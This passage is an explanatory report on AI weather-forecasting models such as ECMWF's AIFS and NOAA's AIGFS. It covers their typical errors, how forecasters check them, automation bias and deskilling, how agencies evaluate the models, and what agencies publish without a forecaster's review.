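Some errors come from what the model leaves out. AIFS has a grid spacing of roughly 30 kilometres, so a violent thunderstorm can fit between two points. HRES has a finer grid, at about 0.1 degrees, and loses less of this detail. AIFS also gives values only every six hours and has no output for wind gusts, according to Karmouche and colleagues. If a squall crosses a harbour at 15:00, the forecasts for 12:00 and 18:00 could both be accurate and still show no sign of it.

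Post-processing can estimate gusts from the average wind, but if the model underestimates the average wind, the estimated gusts will also be too weak.

### Errors that arrive with the analysis

Errors in the starting data can also carry into an AI model's forecast, as they do in physics-based models. An AI model can also do worse when its starting data differ from the analyses it was trained on. While preparing to upgrade its physics-based system in May 2026, ECMWF found that the first version of AIFS ENS performed worse when started from the new system's data. ECMWF therefore fine-tuned a second version on that data and introduced it on the same day as the upgrade. An outside group that runs an AI model from ECMWF's analysis might not notice that such an upgrade had made its forecasts worse.

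AI models can also inherit errors from their training data. Physics-based models have trouble with still nights, when cold air settles near the ground. Wessel and colleagues found a weaker form of the same day-and-night pattern in the AI ensembles' scores. They suggest that the AI models may have learned it from their training archives, which were made partly with a physics-based model.

Physics-based models have other faults. The GFS was badly wrong about Hurricane Melissa, and *Assessing the physical realism* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) mentions long-standing biases in physics-based forecasts of stable, large-scale weather patterns. ECMWF intended its 2026 upgrade partly to reduce known problems with sudden, heavy local rain, according to AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF's key forecasting systems* (2026). Forecasters at an agency that went back to physics-based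 models would still have errors to catch, including more false alarms for record heat.

### Errors a forecaster could see on a chart

Some of these errors look wrong to anyone who knows the weather, while others look like an ordinary forecast. The table sorts them on that basis:

| Error | How it looks on a chart | State in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Rain without cloud | Visible if the chart shows both | Possible wherever nothing links the two |
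| Tiny amounts of desert rain | Visible, especially in ten-day totals | Still present in AIFS ENS |
| False patterns under high ground | Visible, mostly after day ten | ECMWF is investigating |
| False rain at fixed points | Visible on a dry day, plausible on a wet one | Fixed in July 2025 |
| Half-covered sky instead of overcast or clear | Plausible for one town, suspicious across a region | ECMWF lists it for AIFS Single |
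| Peak wind too weak | Plausible | Improved, but still present |
| Record heat too low | Plausible | Much reduced in AI ensembles |
| Too much spread in an ensemble | Plausible | ECMWF is investigating |
| Worse forecasts after a change in the analysis | Plausible | Retraining can fix it |

The most visible errors are mostly harmless, such as a forecast of a tenth of a millimetre of rain in the Sahara. A forecast of 25 metres per second winds for a storm that will bring 35 is far more dangerous, and it is harder to spot because it looks like a good forecast of a weaker storm.

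The day's weather can also make an error harder to detect. The false rain in the Fens stood out under high pressure, but when real rain was falling, the model added the false rain to it, and ECMWF says this was harder to detect with certainty. Sometimes even specialists can't tell whether there is an error. In tests from February 2025, showers and thunderstorms supplied 47% of the world's rain in AIFS Single and 56% in the physics-based model, although total rainfall was similar in both. ECMWF says it is hard to verify which is right.

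To catch a plausible error, a forecaster needs to compare the forecast with something else, such as fresh observations, the model's past biases or another model. A second AI model may be a poor choice. Zhang and colleagues found that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events, perhaps because all three were trained on ERA5. If all three forecast a storm with winds of 25 metres per second and a physics-based model forecasts 35, the higher forecast deserves a closer look, because the agreement among the AI models is weaker evidence than it appears.

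## Can a forecaster recognise a bad AI forecast in time?

A forecaster can test a suspicious AI forecast in five main ways: compare it with the latest observations, compare it with a physics-based model, look at the spread of an ensemble, look for physical inconsistencies, and recall how the model has gone wrong before. Few published sources say how long each check takes. One exception is the Weather Company forecaster's figure of half an hour to see what a new model run had changed. Agencies' timetables also show how long a forecaster has to wait for the data the checks need.

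### One storm, five checks

Suppose that early on a Wednesday ECMWF's AIFS Single, started from the 00 UTC analysis, predicts winds of 25 metres per second off a northern European coast at 18:00 on Thursday. The storm will really bring 35. (The storm and its numbers are invented.)

The first predicted values are for 06:00, so the forecaster can compare them with observations from ships, buoys and satellites at that hour. Suppose a buoy near the young storm shows a pressure 6 hectopascals lower than predicted. Either the storm is deepening faster than the model predicted or the buoy is faulty, and neighbouring readings should help the forecaster tell which. A match would be less informative, because a forecast that is accurate at hour 6 can still go wrong by hour 42.

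ECMWF's physics-based model predicts a stronger wind, of 35 metres per second. The disagreement gives the forecaster something to investigate, though it doesn't show which model is right. Dale, the Met Office's AI chief, told Tech Monitor that physics-based models are vital for explaining why a forecast unfolds as it does. The forecaster might trace the stronger wind to a steep temperature contrast near the storm's centre, then look for signs of it in satellite images.

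If ten of the 50 predictions in an ensemble exceed 33 metres per second, a forecast of 25 looks optimistic. If the predictions instead clustered around 25, that would be weaker evidence that 25 is right, because AI ensembles tend to underestimate peak winds in all their predictions at once.

Next the forecaster can ask whether the wind fits the pressure map. Away from the ground, and where the pressure lines are fairly straight, a simple formula gives the approximate wind:

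wind speed = pressure difference / (distance × air density × Coriolis parameter)

The Coriolis parameter represents the effect of the Earth's rotation, and is about 0.00012 per second at 55°N. If the AI forecast has pressure changing by 5 hectopascals (500 pascals) over 100 kilometres, the formula gives 500 / (100,000 × 1.2 × 0.00012), or about 35 metres per second. Friction slows the wind near the sea to roughly 70% of that, or 24 metres per second. The forecast of 25 metres per second therefore passes, even though it is badly wrong, because the model has flattened the pressure pattern and the wind together. The check would catch a forecast of 10 metres per second on the same map. In a training session for forecasters, *what you need to be aware of when using ECMWF’s ML models*, Plumridge and Haiden (2025) warn that machine-learning forecasts lack some of the consistency built into physics-based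 models.

Finally, the forecaster remembers that AI models have underestimated the peak winds of storms like this one. Plumridge and Haiden explain that this is partly because wind speed can't fall below zero, and a forecast that runs slightly low tends to get a smaller average error. The forecaster therefore has reason to raise the 25, but can't know exactly by how much.

The table shows how long each check has to wait for its material.

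| Check | Wait after the AI forecast arrives | Does it need a physics-based forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observations | None for readings already in | No |
| Physics-based forecast | None on ECMWF's standard schedule, about 110 minutes in the US | Yes |
| Ensemble spread | 55 minutes after AIFS Single's first output | No, if there is an AI ensemble |
| Physical consistency | None | No |
| Past biases | None | No, but it needs a record of past scores |

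The American figure is the gap between the run times of AIGFS and the GFS. A forecaster who doesn't want to wait can compare the new AI forecast with the previous GFS run, which is six hours older, but some of the disagreement will then come from the older starting data.

The third column understates how much the checks depend on physics-based models. AIFS usually starts from an analysis that draws on a short forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model, so switching that model off would remove its usual starting point. An agency could still retire its own model and rely on another centre's, and the reduced need for computing would tempt many. But if every centre did so, forecasters would lose the comparison that helped most with this storm. No centre seems close to doing so. The Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* says that physics-based models still underpin the agency's forecasts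 and severe weather warnings, while its scientists assess Google's WeatherNext 3 in experimental workflows.

WeatherNext 3 takes in live satellite and other observations directly. That should improve its forecasts, but it slightly weakens the first check. A reading the model has already used is poor independent evidence, so the forecaster needs a newer one.

### What forecasters want to know before they trust a model

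Forecasters need experience with a model to remember its biases. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters, each from a different office, between October 2021 and May 2022. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half. Beforehand, the forecasters rated 20 features of a forecasting tool as essential, useful or unnecessary. During the interview, each forecaster thought aloud while examining one of two AI prototypes. One estimated the chance of large hail, and the other the type of storm to expect.

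At least half the forecasters said it was essential, both in training and on shift, to compare a tool with observations, see what data went into it, and know how accurate it had been and how it tended to fail. They differed on how much of a tool's inner workings they needed to understand. One said, "I don't trust black boxes," while another was happy not to know what was in a model if it performed well. Several said they came to trust a tool by using it repeatedly in their own area, and one described building a mental library of which model does better in which kind of weather.

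Such a library can go out of date when developers update the model. ECMWF introduced its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, in July 2025 and replaced the first version in May 2026, so forecasters had one northern winter to learn how that version behaved. A forecaster who keeps correcting for a fault that developers have fixed will add an error to a good forecast.

Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use in Operational Forecasting*, combined the 16 interviews with 13 more about coastal fog, which ran until July 2023. The researchers told 17 of the 29 forecasters that the product under review used AI, and gave the other 12 the same technical details but called it "new guidance". When those 12 learned that it was AI, none thought worse of it and some were more enthusiastic. None of the 29 opposed the use of AI in forecasting, though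 Wirz and colleagues caution that opponents may have declined to take part or kept their views to themselves.

McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* lists the forecasters' main fears: that people will rely on AI products in conditions they don't suit, that the models are too opaque for some forecasters to feel confident in them, that the models will miss rare events, and that they will replace forecasters or remove them from the process. One forecaster called replacement "kind of a scary thought" but called the technology exciting in the same answer. Forecasters interviewed later had more reservations, as they began to see AI products in real use.

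A larger survey suggests that forecasters don't hold AI to a different standard. In 2021, David Harrison and colleagues asked 133 forecasters, researchers and students at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed to rate what would make a new product useful to them. They found few differences between how respondents judged AI products and other products.

These studies record what people said about tools, mostly before global AI models reached forecasting offices. WMAR, a Baltimore television station, now reports that Weather Service forecasters use AI daily. But interviews can't show whether they can tell good AI forecasts from bad ones.

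### Accepting too much and overriding too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The clearest experiments on it come from outside weather forecasting. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

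Forecasters have some protection that those radiologists lacked, because they usually see several models that disagree and find out within days which was right. But they have less time when a storm is close. There seems to be no comparable experiment on forecasters using global AI models, but one forecaster interviewed by Wirz and colleagues showed a hint of the problem. The forecaster would "probably think it's better" if a product used machine learning, but admitted that this was probably the wrong way to think about it.

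Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and override a good machine forecast, as may have happened with the tornado signals near Pittsburgh. McGovern reports a related trial in which testbed participants rated seven-day forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and the GFS over five weeks in spring 2024. All the forecasts started from the GFS analysis, and participants rated them after the event by comparing them with an analysis of the actual weather. They rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast best on four. Both forecasters and non-forecasters put the GFS first.

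Participants preferred the GFS more often than it did better on objective scores. McGovern's slides suggest that people probably liked the more realistic detail in its maps. If people prefer a more detailed but less accurate forecast even when they can see what happened, they may well prefer it before the outcome is known. Some of that preference could be sensible, though, because many scores improve when a forecast is blurred, and a forecaster may find a sharp but slightly misplaced front more useful than a blurred one.

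A map's smoothness mostly reflects the kind of model that made it. Plumridge and Haiden show that ECMWF's physics-based model keeps realistic amounts of energy in its winds down to features about 100 kilometres across. In AIFS Single, the energy starts to drop at features about 1,000 kilometres across on the first day and 2,000 by the tenth. Its forecasts look smooth whether or not they are accurate.

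Newer models may remove even that clue. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* (2026) describes a way to train its FastNet model to keep small features crisp. Blurring can hide important signals and mask errors, as the agency points out, but a misplaced front will look more convincing if it is crisp. Forecasters will therefore have to rely more on comparisons and less on appearance.

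Agreement between successive runs can also mislead forecasters, who often gain confidence from it. ECMWF measures how much its forecasts jump around by adding up the changes between successive forecasts for one day and comparing the total with the net change. If four forecasts of Thursday's wind are 25, 29, 26 and 30 metres per second, the changes add up to 11 but the net change is only 5. On a similar measure, AIFS Single's predictions of the large-scale pressure pattern were about 15% less jumpy than the physics-based model's, although the two were much alike up to three days ahead. The AI models in the 2024 trial were less consistent than the GFS. A forecaster who has learned what a sudden change means in one model can't assume it means the same in another.

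Forecasters can partly guard against both mistakes by writing down what they expect, based on the observations, before they open the AI forecast. This would take a few minutes and give them their own forecast to compare with the AI's.

### Snellman's warning

Forecasters can recognise a bad AI forecast in time only if they still know how to make a forecast themselves. In 1977 Leonard Snellman, a scientist at the National Weather Service, warned of a "meteorological cancer", his term for the growing tendency of forecasters to pass on computer guidance instead of analysing the weather themselves. He feared that forecasters who did this would lose their skill and be unable to help when the guidance failed.

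Nearly fifty years later, researchers have still done little to measure directly whether he was right. Forecasters' edits now improve the best guidance less than they once did, but that could happen without any loss of skill. If a forecaster's own temperature predictions miss by an average of 2 degrees every year while the model's average error falls from 3 degrees to 1.5, the forecaster becomes less accurate than the model without getting any worse. To measure deskilling, researchers would have to give forecasters the same kind of task without guidance at intervals over many years, and nobody seems to have published such a series.

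Other trades provide some evidence. In 2025 the Polish gastroenterologist Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the map display. Reviewing a forecast is nearly all mental work, so the pilots' result is discouraging if it applies to forecasters.

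Practice might prevent some of the loss. One forecaster told Cains and colleagues about gaining confidence in the guidance from small case studies of past summer storms. An agency could use recorded storms in the same way, including some in which the AI model was badly wrong. Forecasters would then see failures that might otherwise come up once in several years. They would need time away from the forecasting desk to do this.

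### Too many forecasts to read

Forecasters have little time to review AI forecasts. Five former directors of the National Weather Service wrote in an open letter in May 2025 that the agency had lost more than 10% of its staff in a few months through dismissals and early departures. That August, the government allowed it to hire about 450 people. New recruits can fill shifts, but they need years to gain the experience that reviewers rely on.

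The amount of material keeps growing. Dale says the Met Office takes in roughly 215 billion observations and produces 18 terabytes of data a day. A five-minute review of each of its nearly 300 text products would take one person about 25 hours.

Nobody can inspect every prediction in a very large ensemble. Spending ten seconds on each of DeepMind's 1,000 predictions for a cyclone would take a forecaster two hours and 47 minutes, nearly the whole of the Hurricane Center's forecast cycle. There is little reason to try, because one absurd prediction in a thousand hardly changes a probability, and a fault that affects all of them, such as winds that are too weak, will also show up in the average. A forecaster can check the average, the extremes and a few predictions from each group of similar ones.

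Ramsdale thinks forecasters' methods have changed little in decades, although they have far more data. They start with the large-scale weather pattern and work down to local detail, choosing what to examine as they go. He says having too much data can push them towards familiar sources that aren't necessarily the most valuable. Forecasters in the American interviews described the same pressure. "There's so much out there now that you gotta pick and choose," one said.

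### Sending only the doubtful forecasts to a person

Software could help choose which forecasts a person reviews. It could flag a forecast when the AI model and a physics-based model disagree by an unusual amount, when the ensemble spread is wide, when a value is close to a local record, or when the forecast shows rain without cloud. Reviewers make most of these checks themselves, but a computer can apply them to every town in seconds. In the storm example, a rule that flagged any difference above 8 metres per second between the two models would have sent the forecast to a person as soon as both models' forecasts had arrived.

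Ramsdale has described Met Office research, still under way in 2024, on a machine-learning system that would learn from past severe weather warnings and point forecasters to the times, places or tools that deserve attention. Such a system should be good at spotting the kinds of weather that led to warnings before. It may be less useful for spotting a faulty AI forecast, because a storm that the AI forecast makes too weak will look like weather that needed no warning.

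The testbed work on severe storms is the closest thing to a trial in weather forecasting, but the forecasters themselves chose which storms to leave to the software, so the work didn't test automatic flags.

Medicine has a randomised trial of using software to decide which cases get more human review. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 on 80,000 Swedish women whose mammograms would normally have gone to two radiologists. For half the women, chosen at random, software rated the risk, and only the riskiest images went to two radiologists while the rest went to one. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and they found slightly more cancers than with the usual method. At least one radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial supports giving doubtful cases more attention but doesn't show that the others can safely go without review.

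Wrong forecasts that look ordinary remain the weak point. If every model predicts winds of 25 metres per second and they reach 35, no rule that flags disagreement between models will catch the error. Forecasters may also come to treat the absence of a flag as approval, which would be another form of automation bias.

Weather agencies can at least measure how often bad forecasts go unreviewed. They know what the weather was within a day, whereas a hospital may wait years to learn that a reader missed a cancer. Verification software can check every unreviewed forecast and count the ones that were seriously wrong. If the flags miss two bad forecasts in every 900, the agency can decide whether that is acceptable or lower the threshold so that forecasters review more.

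## How do agencies test an AI model before they rely on it?

Pre-operational evaluation tests the model instead of each forecast, so it costs no warning time on the day of a storm. It usually has seven steps:

1. Run the model on past weather that was not in its training data, and score the results. Meteorologists call these reruns hindcasts.
2. Run it in real time beside the existing model.
3. Break the scores down by variable, region and season.
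4. Study individual severe events.
5. Ask forecasters how it performs.
6. Decide whether to make it operational.
7. Keep scoring it afterwards.

The hindcasts must use years left out of training, because a network can partly memorise weather it has trained on, which would inflate its score. Google DeepMind tuned an operational version of GraphCast on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), which compares that version with a high-resolution American model, therefore starts its test in 2022.

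### ECMWF's AIFS

ECMWF began running AIFS experimentally in October 2023, on a grid with points about one degree apart, and moved to a 0.25-degree grid in February 2024. In *AIFS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) tested the finer version on the weather of 2022, using two ten-day forecasts a day. They compared it with ECMWF's physics-based model separately for the tropics, Europe, and the rest of each hemisphere. From the second day on, AIFS generally had lower errors through most of the atmosphere, often by around 10%. Its rain forecasts were better in the tropics, but elsewhere they were worse at short range and better only later.

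The result for the first day depended on what the team counted as the truth. AIFS's wind forecasts looked worse than the physics-based model's when the team measured both against ECMWF's analyses, but not when it used readings from weather balloons. The analyses are made partly from the physics-based model's own short forecasts, so Lang and colleagues suggest that they share some of its errors. Suppose the true temperature is 10°C, the physics-based model predicts 11°C and the analysis gives 10.6°C. Measured against the analysis, an AI forecast of exactly 10°C is off by 0.6 degrees and the physics-based forecast by only 0.4. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Verification of AI-models in Operational Centers* (2025), the programme of a workshop in Montreal, calls this problem "incestuousness".

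Long tests matter too. When Lang's team also compared AIFS with GraphCast, one model could lead for several weeks before the other moved ahead, so a one-month trial might have favored either.

The team published the model's defects along with its scores. Its forecasts became blurrier at longer lead times, it predicted tropical cyclones that were too weak, and the physics-based model was better in the stratosphere.

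AIFS became operational on February 25, 2025, after 16 months of experimental running. The operational version differed from the one Lang's team had tested. In *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan explain that ECMWF trained it on data through 2022, so 2022 could no longer be used as a test year. ECMWF also added variables such as cloud cover and snowfall, and limited the output in ways that reduced an excess of light rain. Pinnington and colleagues acknowledge that the model still had difficulty predicting small-scale extremes.

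One case study examined a snowstorm that hit the American Gulf Coast on January 21, 2025, an event expected there roughly once in a century. AIFS forecast it accurately four days ahead. This is good evidence that the model can predict weather with no close match in its training data, but one success can't show how often it would miss such a storm.

ECMWF had asked its member states and other users for feedback during the experimental period, but Pinnington and his co-authors wrote at the launch that they could "now begin to understand", with help from forecasters, how AIFS handled individual events. So part of the forecasters' evaluation came after the decision to launch AIFS.

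That order is less alarming because "operational" at ECMWF means that a system is openly available and supported around the clock, as Florian Pappenberger, the director of forecasts and services, explained in the launch announcement (ECMWF, 2025). The physics-based model kept running beside the AI model, and national weather services could decide how much to use each.

The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on July 1, 2025. It scored better than the physics-based ensemble for most variables, although Plumridge and Haiden noted in November that ECMWF still had to fix a problem in the stratosphere. Skill for daily rainfall was about 15% higher from July to October, but they point out that this was only 3% of the distance between a forecast with no skill and a perfect one, a rise from roughly 20% to 23%. They also found that AIFS Single improved temperature forecasts greatly in flat country,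 while a physics-based model with a 4.4-kilometre grid gave more consistent gains in mountains, so Swiss and Dutch forecasters might reasonably reach different verdicts.

ECMWF replaced both AI models on May 12, 2026. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Altintas, Kuilman and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan to run the old and new versions in parallel, partly so that users could check that their software could read the new files. Users would have about one working month to try the final candidate, compared with about three for the physics-based upgrade due the same day. One month in spring can't show how a model handles autumn windstorms, so any evidence on those had to come from hindcasts or earlier test runs.

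### NOAA's AIGFS

NOAA started with DeepMind's GraphCast and retrained it on NOAA's own analyses, because those would supply the starting data for its daily forecasts. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* noted in 2024 that NOAA had not yet fully published its method. Tabas, Wang and colleagues published the main account in March 2025, in *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction*.

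The team used NOAA analyses from March 2021 to the end of 2022 to train the model and decide when to stop training. It kept all of 2023 for the test and made two forecasts a day, 730 in total. It tried two versions of the model, one with a short round of fine-tuning aimed at longer lead times and one with fuller training that began with single six-hour steps.

Both versions often did worse than the physics-based GFS in the first two days, but after that they were more accurate on wind, humidity, rain and the large-scale pressure pattern. At ten days, their error in the pressure pattern was about 10% smaller. The fine-tuned version's temperature results again depended on the reference data. Its errors were larger than the GFS's for the first four or five days when measured against NOAA's analyses, but smaller after the first day when measured against ERA5.

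Tabas and colleagues also ran the models in real time, starting with the fine-tuned version on April 28, 2024. When Typhoon Gaemi approached Taiwan that July, two successive GFS forecasts put its track too far to the right, while the AI model correctly predicted landfall on the north-east coast. An earlier AI forecast had put the track too far to the left. For the Atlantic storms in the trial, both AI versions predicted tracks better than the GFS but intensity worse at every lead time. The team thought squared-error training made the predicted storms too weak, and planned to change it.

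In spring 2025 NOAA made the runs part of Project EAGLE, an experimental programme for comparing AI models with its existing ones in near-real time. *NOAA's Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances* (Frolov, Wang and colleagues) says the aim is to apply the same measures NOAA uses for its main models. Carley told WVTF that the team decided that summer that its models were ready. In October, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) still described cyclone intensity forecasts as "somewhat degraded" and said a more comprehensive review of the scores would follow within weeks. AIGFS became operational on December 17.

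Carley explained how NOAA expected forecasters to work around another defect, the coarse grid. If a winter storm approached the east coast, a forecaster could take its track from AIGFS, then add local detail from finer physics-based models and personal knowledge of the area. NOAA therefore judged AIGFS good enough to guide a forecaster, which is a lower standard than being good enough to publish without a forecaster's review.

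NOAA's published documents conflict on when the AIGFS's training was changed to improve its hurricane intensity forecasts. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, the December version had a new training score that made these forecasts comparable to the GFS's. But the National Weather Service notice *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) lists the replacement of squared-error training as a change made on July 27, 2026. The notice is probably right, since it fits what Wang and colleagues wrote two months before the launch. In the spring of 2026, a forecaster would have needed to know which document was right to decide whether to raise the AIGFS's wind forecast for a hurricane.

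Users also had little time to prepare for the upgrade. It took effect with the 12 UTC run, and the National Weather Service sent the notice at 19:20 UTC the same day. In the notice, the agency claims better forecasts of cyclone intensity and rain, and less blurring, but gives no scores.

Public monitoring also began late. The National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) announced websites with the models' scores on June 17, exactly six months after the launch. The websites had been up for less than six weeks when NOAA replaced the December version. NOAA may have been watching the scores internally before June 17. Shi, Bentley and colleagues report in *Development of Operational Verification Capability* that the December version significantly improved on the GFS's pressure pattern and reduced its temperature bias over the contiguous United States.

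### The Hurricane Center's trial

The National Hurricane Center spent the 2024 and 2025 seasons learning how AI models behave. These included DeepMind's cyclone model and the global AI models from NOAA and ECMWF. Hogsett says in his National Weather Service interview that the center and its partners tested and verified the models before using any of them for operational decisions. As forecasters gained experience during 2025, they began using the models as guidance.

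Forecasters had played little part in earlier evaluations. In April 2024, Ebert-Uphoff, Stewart and colleagues warned in *A Research Agenda for the Evaluation of AI-Based Weather Forecasting Models* that developers were getting almost no feedback from forecasters and that no protocol existed for deciding when an AI model was ready. The group was building an archive of AI forecasts going back to September 2021 and scoring the cyclones in it by the center's rules.

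The center's trial overlapped with real use, but forecasters still wrote every advisory, so a bad AI track could not reach the public without a person seeing it first. Forecaster review made it safer to try the models before the evaluation was complete. An agency that planned to publish AI forecasts automatically would not have this protection, so it would need to finish more of its testing before publishing.

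### When the training target is also the test

WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports one of the main concerns of the more than 200 experts who attended the Montreal workshop in October 2025. Meteorologists have traditionally used scores to judge finished forecasts, but developers of AI models often use the same scores in training. A good score is then weaker evidence that the forecast is useful, because it partly shows that the training worked as intended.

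GraphCast is an example. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) sets out the full formula for its training target, which in simplified form is

training target = average of [weight × (forecast − analysis)²].

The weights depend on the variable, the height and the area around each grid point. Tabas and colleagues judged their version mainly by the root mean squared error, which for a single variable is

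RMSE = √(average of [area weight × (forecast − analysis)²]).

The training and test scores are the same apart from the square root and some of the weights. Testing on 2023 guards against a network that has memorised old weather, but not against one that has learned to make cautious forecasts because they score well, since they will also score well in 2023.

Suppose a port lowers its cranes for the day if the forecast wind reaches 20 metres per second at any time. The wind turns out to be 8 metres per second at noon and 24 at 18:00. Here is how three forecasts would score:

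| Forecast | Noon | 18:00 | Sum of squared errors | Does the port lower its cranes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gale, six hours early | 24 | 8 | 512 | Yes |
| No gale | 8 | 8 | 256 | No |
| Moderate wind all afternoon | 16 | 16 | 128 | No |

The only forecast that protects the cranes gets the worst score because its timing error counts twice, once for the gale it predicted for noon and again for the gale it missed at 18:00. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Lang and colleagues say that AIFS learned to smooth its forecasts to avoid it.

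A model's accuracy also depends on how much weight each part of the atmosphere gets in training. ECMWF and NOAA both gave the upper atmosphere little weight, and both found that their models did worse there than the physics-based ones.

An agency can partly solve the problem by testing with scores that played no part in training. Plumridge and Haiden advise forecasters to look at yes-or-no events and at whether a model's weather varies as much as real weather does. They report that AIFS beat the physics-based model at predicting more than 30 millimetres of rain in a day, on a score that counts hits, misses and false alarms, so its lead doesn't come only from its training target. ECMWF trained the ensemble version on CRPS, which rewards blurring much less, but it also uses a CRPS-based score to judge that version. The score measures one place at a time, so it can't show whether each prediction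 forms a believable storm.

Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues proposed tests for weaknesses that physics-based models mostly don't have, such as variables that contradict each other or weather that changes implausibly from one step to the next. Two years later, Shi and colleagues still listed new measures for AI models as future work. After the Montreal workshop, researchers agreed on a plan to compare AI and physics-based models on a shared dataset. The plan includes checks of physical consistency and extremes, and gives more attention to Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions, which global studies often neglect.

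A better training target can make a model score worse on an old test. NOAA's July 2026 upgrade replaced point-by-point squared error with a target based on spherical harmonics, which describe a weather map as a sum of waves of different sizes. If the new version predicts sharper storms but misplaces some of them, its root-mean-square error (RMSE) could rise even though forecasters would prefer it.

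### Rare storms and new versions

Average scores are also a poor measure of how a model handles rare events. Suppose a new model cuts the error by 10% on 99 days out of 100 and doubles it on the hundredth, when there is a dangerous storm. Its average error is then 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 2, or about 0.91 times the old model's, so it looks 9% better.

Case studies must cover many severe storms to show how reliably a model forecasts them. A model that misses one severe storm in five still has about an even chance of getting three test storms right. With 30 storms, the chance of a perfect record falls to about one in 800. A country is unlikely to have 30 severe storms during a one-year trial.

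Agencies can test AI models on past weather much faster than they can test conventional models. NOAA's AI model takes two minutes to make a ten-day forecast on one graphics chip, so all 730 test forecasts would take about a day. The same number of GFS runs, at two and a half hours each, would take 76 days if run one after another on a much larger computer. An agency could therefore test every new AI version on hundreds of past storms before releasing it.

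An agency needs to test each new version of a model, because it can do worse at something the old one did well. ECMWF ran three versions of AIFS Single in less than fifteen months. If an evaluation has to include a full winter and a full hurricane season in real time, the model may be out of date by the time it passes.

Most of the past storms are in the training data. AIFS Single 1.0 trained on every year from 1979 to 2022, so its hindcast of a famous storm from 1987 would prove little. ECMWF could avoid this problem by training extra copies, each with a different four years left out. Eleven copies would cover the whole period, so every storm could be tested on a copy that had not trained on it. The version in Lang's paper took about a week to train on 64 chips, so eleven copies might take eleven weeks of computing. The copies would differ slightly from the model ECMWF released, but they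 would show how that kind of model handles unfamiliar storms.

A cheaper option is to leave the same set of severe storms out of every version's training data and test each version on them. This would make the model less accurate, because the excluded storms would be the most useful ones to train on.

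## What do agencies release without a forecaster's review?

Weather agencies generally publish raw model output without a forecaster's review and leave warnings to people. They differ most in how they handle products between these two, such as tomorrow's temperature for a town. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. Researchers had tested the models beforehand, but the project partners' published accounts don't mention a forecaster approving each week's messages.

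### Data straight from the model

ECMWF publishes AIFS's output four times a day, as soon as each run finishes, so no forecaster reviews it first. Under ECMWF's licence, anyone may republish the data or sell products based on them, as long as they credit the centre. For example, a developer could use AIFS's wind forecast in a sailing app without asking permission.

ECMWF leaves public warnings to national weather services. Their forecasters can learn that the model underestimates peak winds, but a sailor using the app probably won't know that.

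The centre used to publish charts from other developers' models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and Aurora), but it stopped producing the charts in May 2026, when it introduced the second version of AIFS.

The Hong Kong Observatory also shows the public AI output. Its "Earth Weather" page lets people compare AI models with physics-based ones, according to a newspaper column by 聂 (2026), *大棋盘｜民间「风暴预测」满天飞 内地规范资讯发放 香港可参考？*. In July 2026, before a storm near Hong Kong had formed, some social media pages announced that it was heading for the city. Their claims were more alarming than the raw output of the main models, which already favoured a landfall further east.

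### Routine forecasts

In the United States, local National Weather Service offices usually start from the National Blend of Models, an automatic combination of many models' forecasts. Forecasters change the numbers they think they can improve, and the offices publish the rest unchanged as part of the official forecast.

It is hard to tell how much of the forecast anyone has reviewed, because a forecaster who studies the blend's map for Sunday and agrees with it publishes the same map as a colleague who never opened it. If an office changes 10% of the values, its forecasters may have reviewed anything from 10% to all of them. To find out, the agency would have to record which maps people examined as well as which ones they changed.

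The Norwegian Meteorological Institute runs the weather service Yr with the broadcaster NRK. Computers produce Yr's forecasts for individual places, while meteorologists write the text forecasts and issue the warnings.

The Met Office is more cautious about AI than ECMWF. It has long used machine learning in parts of the forecasting process, but it does not use purely AI-based models in its operational output, according to its *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* (2026). The agency thinks it may combine AI and physics-based models in future, with meteorologists still validating and issuing the forecasts (*AI in weather science*).

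The Met Office plans to involve experts from industries such as aviation and energy while it develops its AI forecast products, rather than "just throw AI-driven data out there" and see how people use them, which Ramsdale calls "the simple thing" in the Met Office's *How will AI weather forecasts make maximum impacts for users?* This caution limits what the Met Office releases under its own name, but British companies can already download AIFS's data from ECMWF.

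### The Shipping Forecast trial

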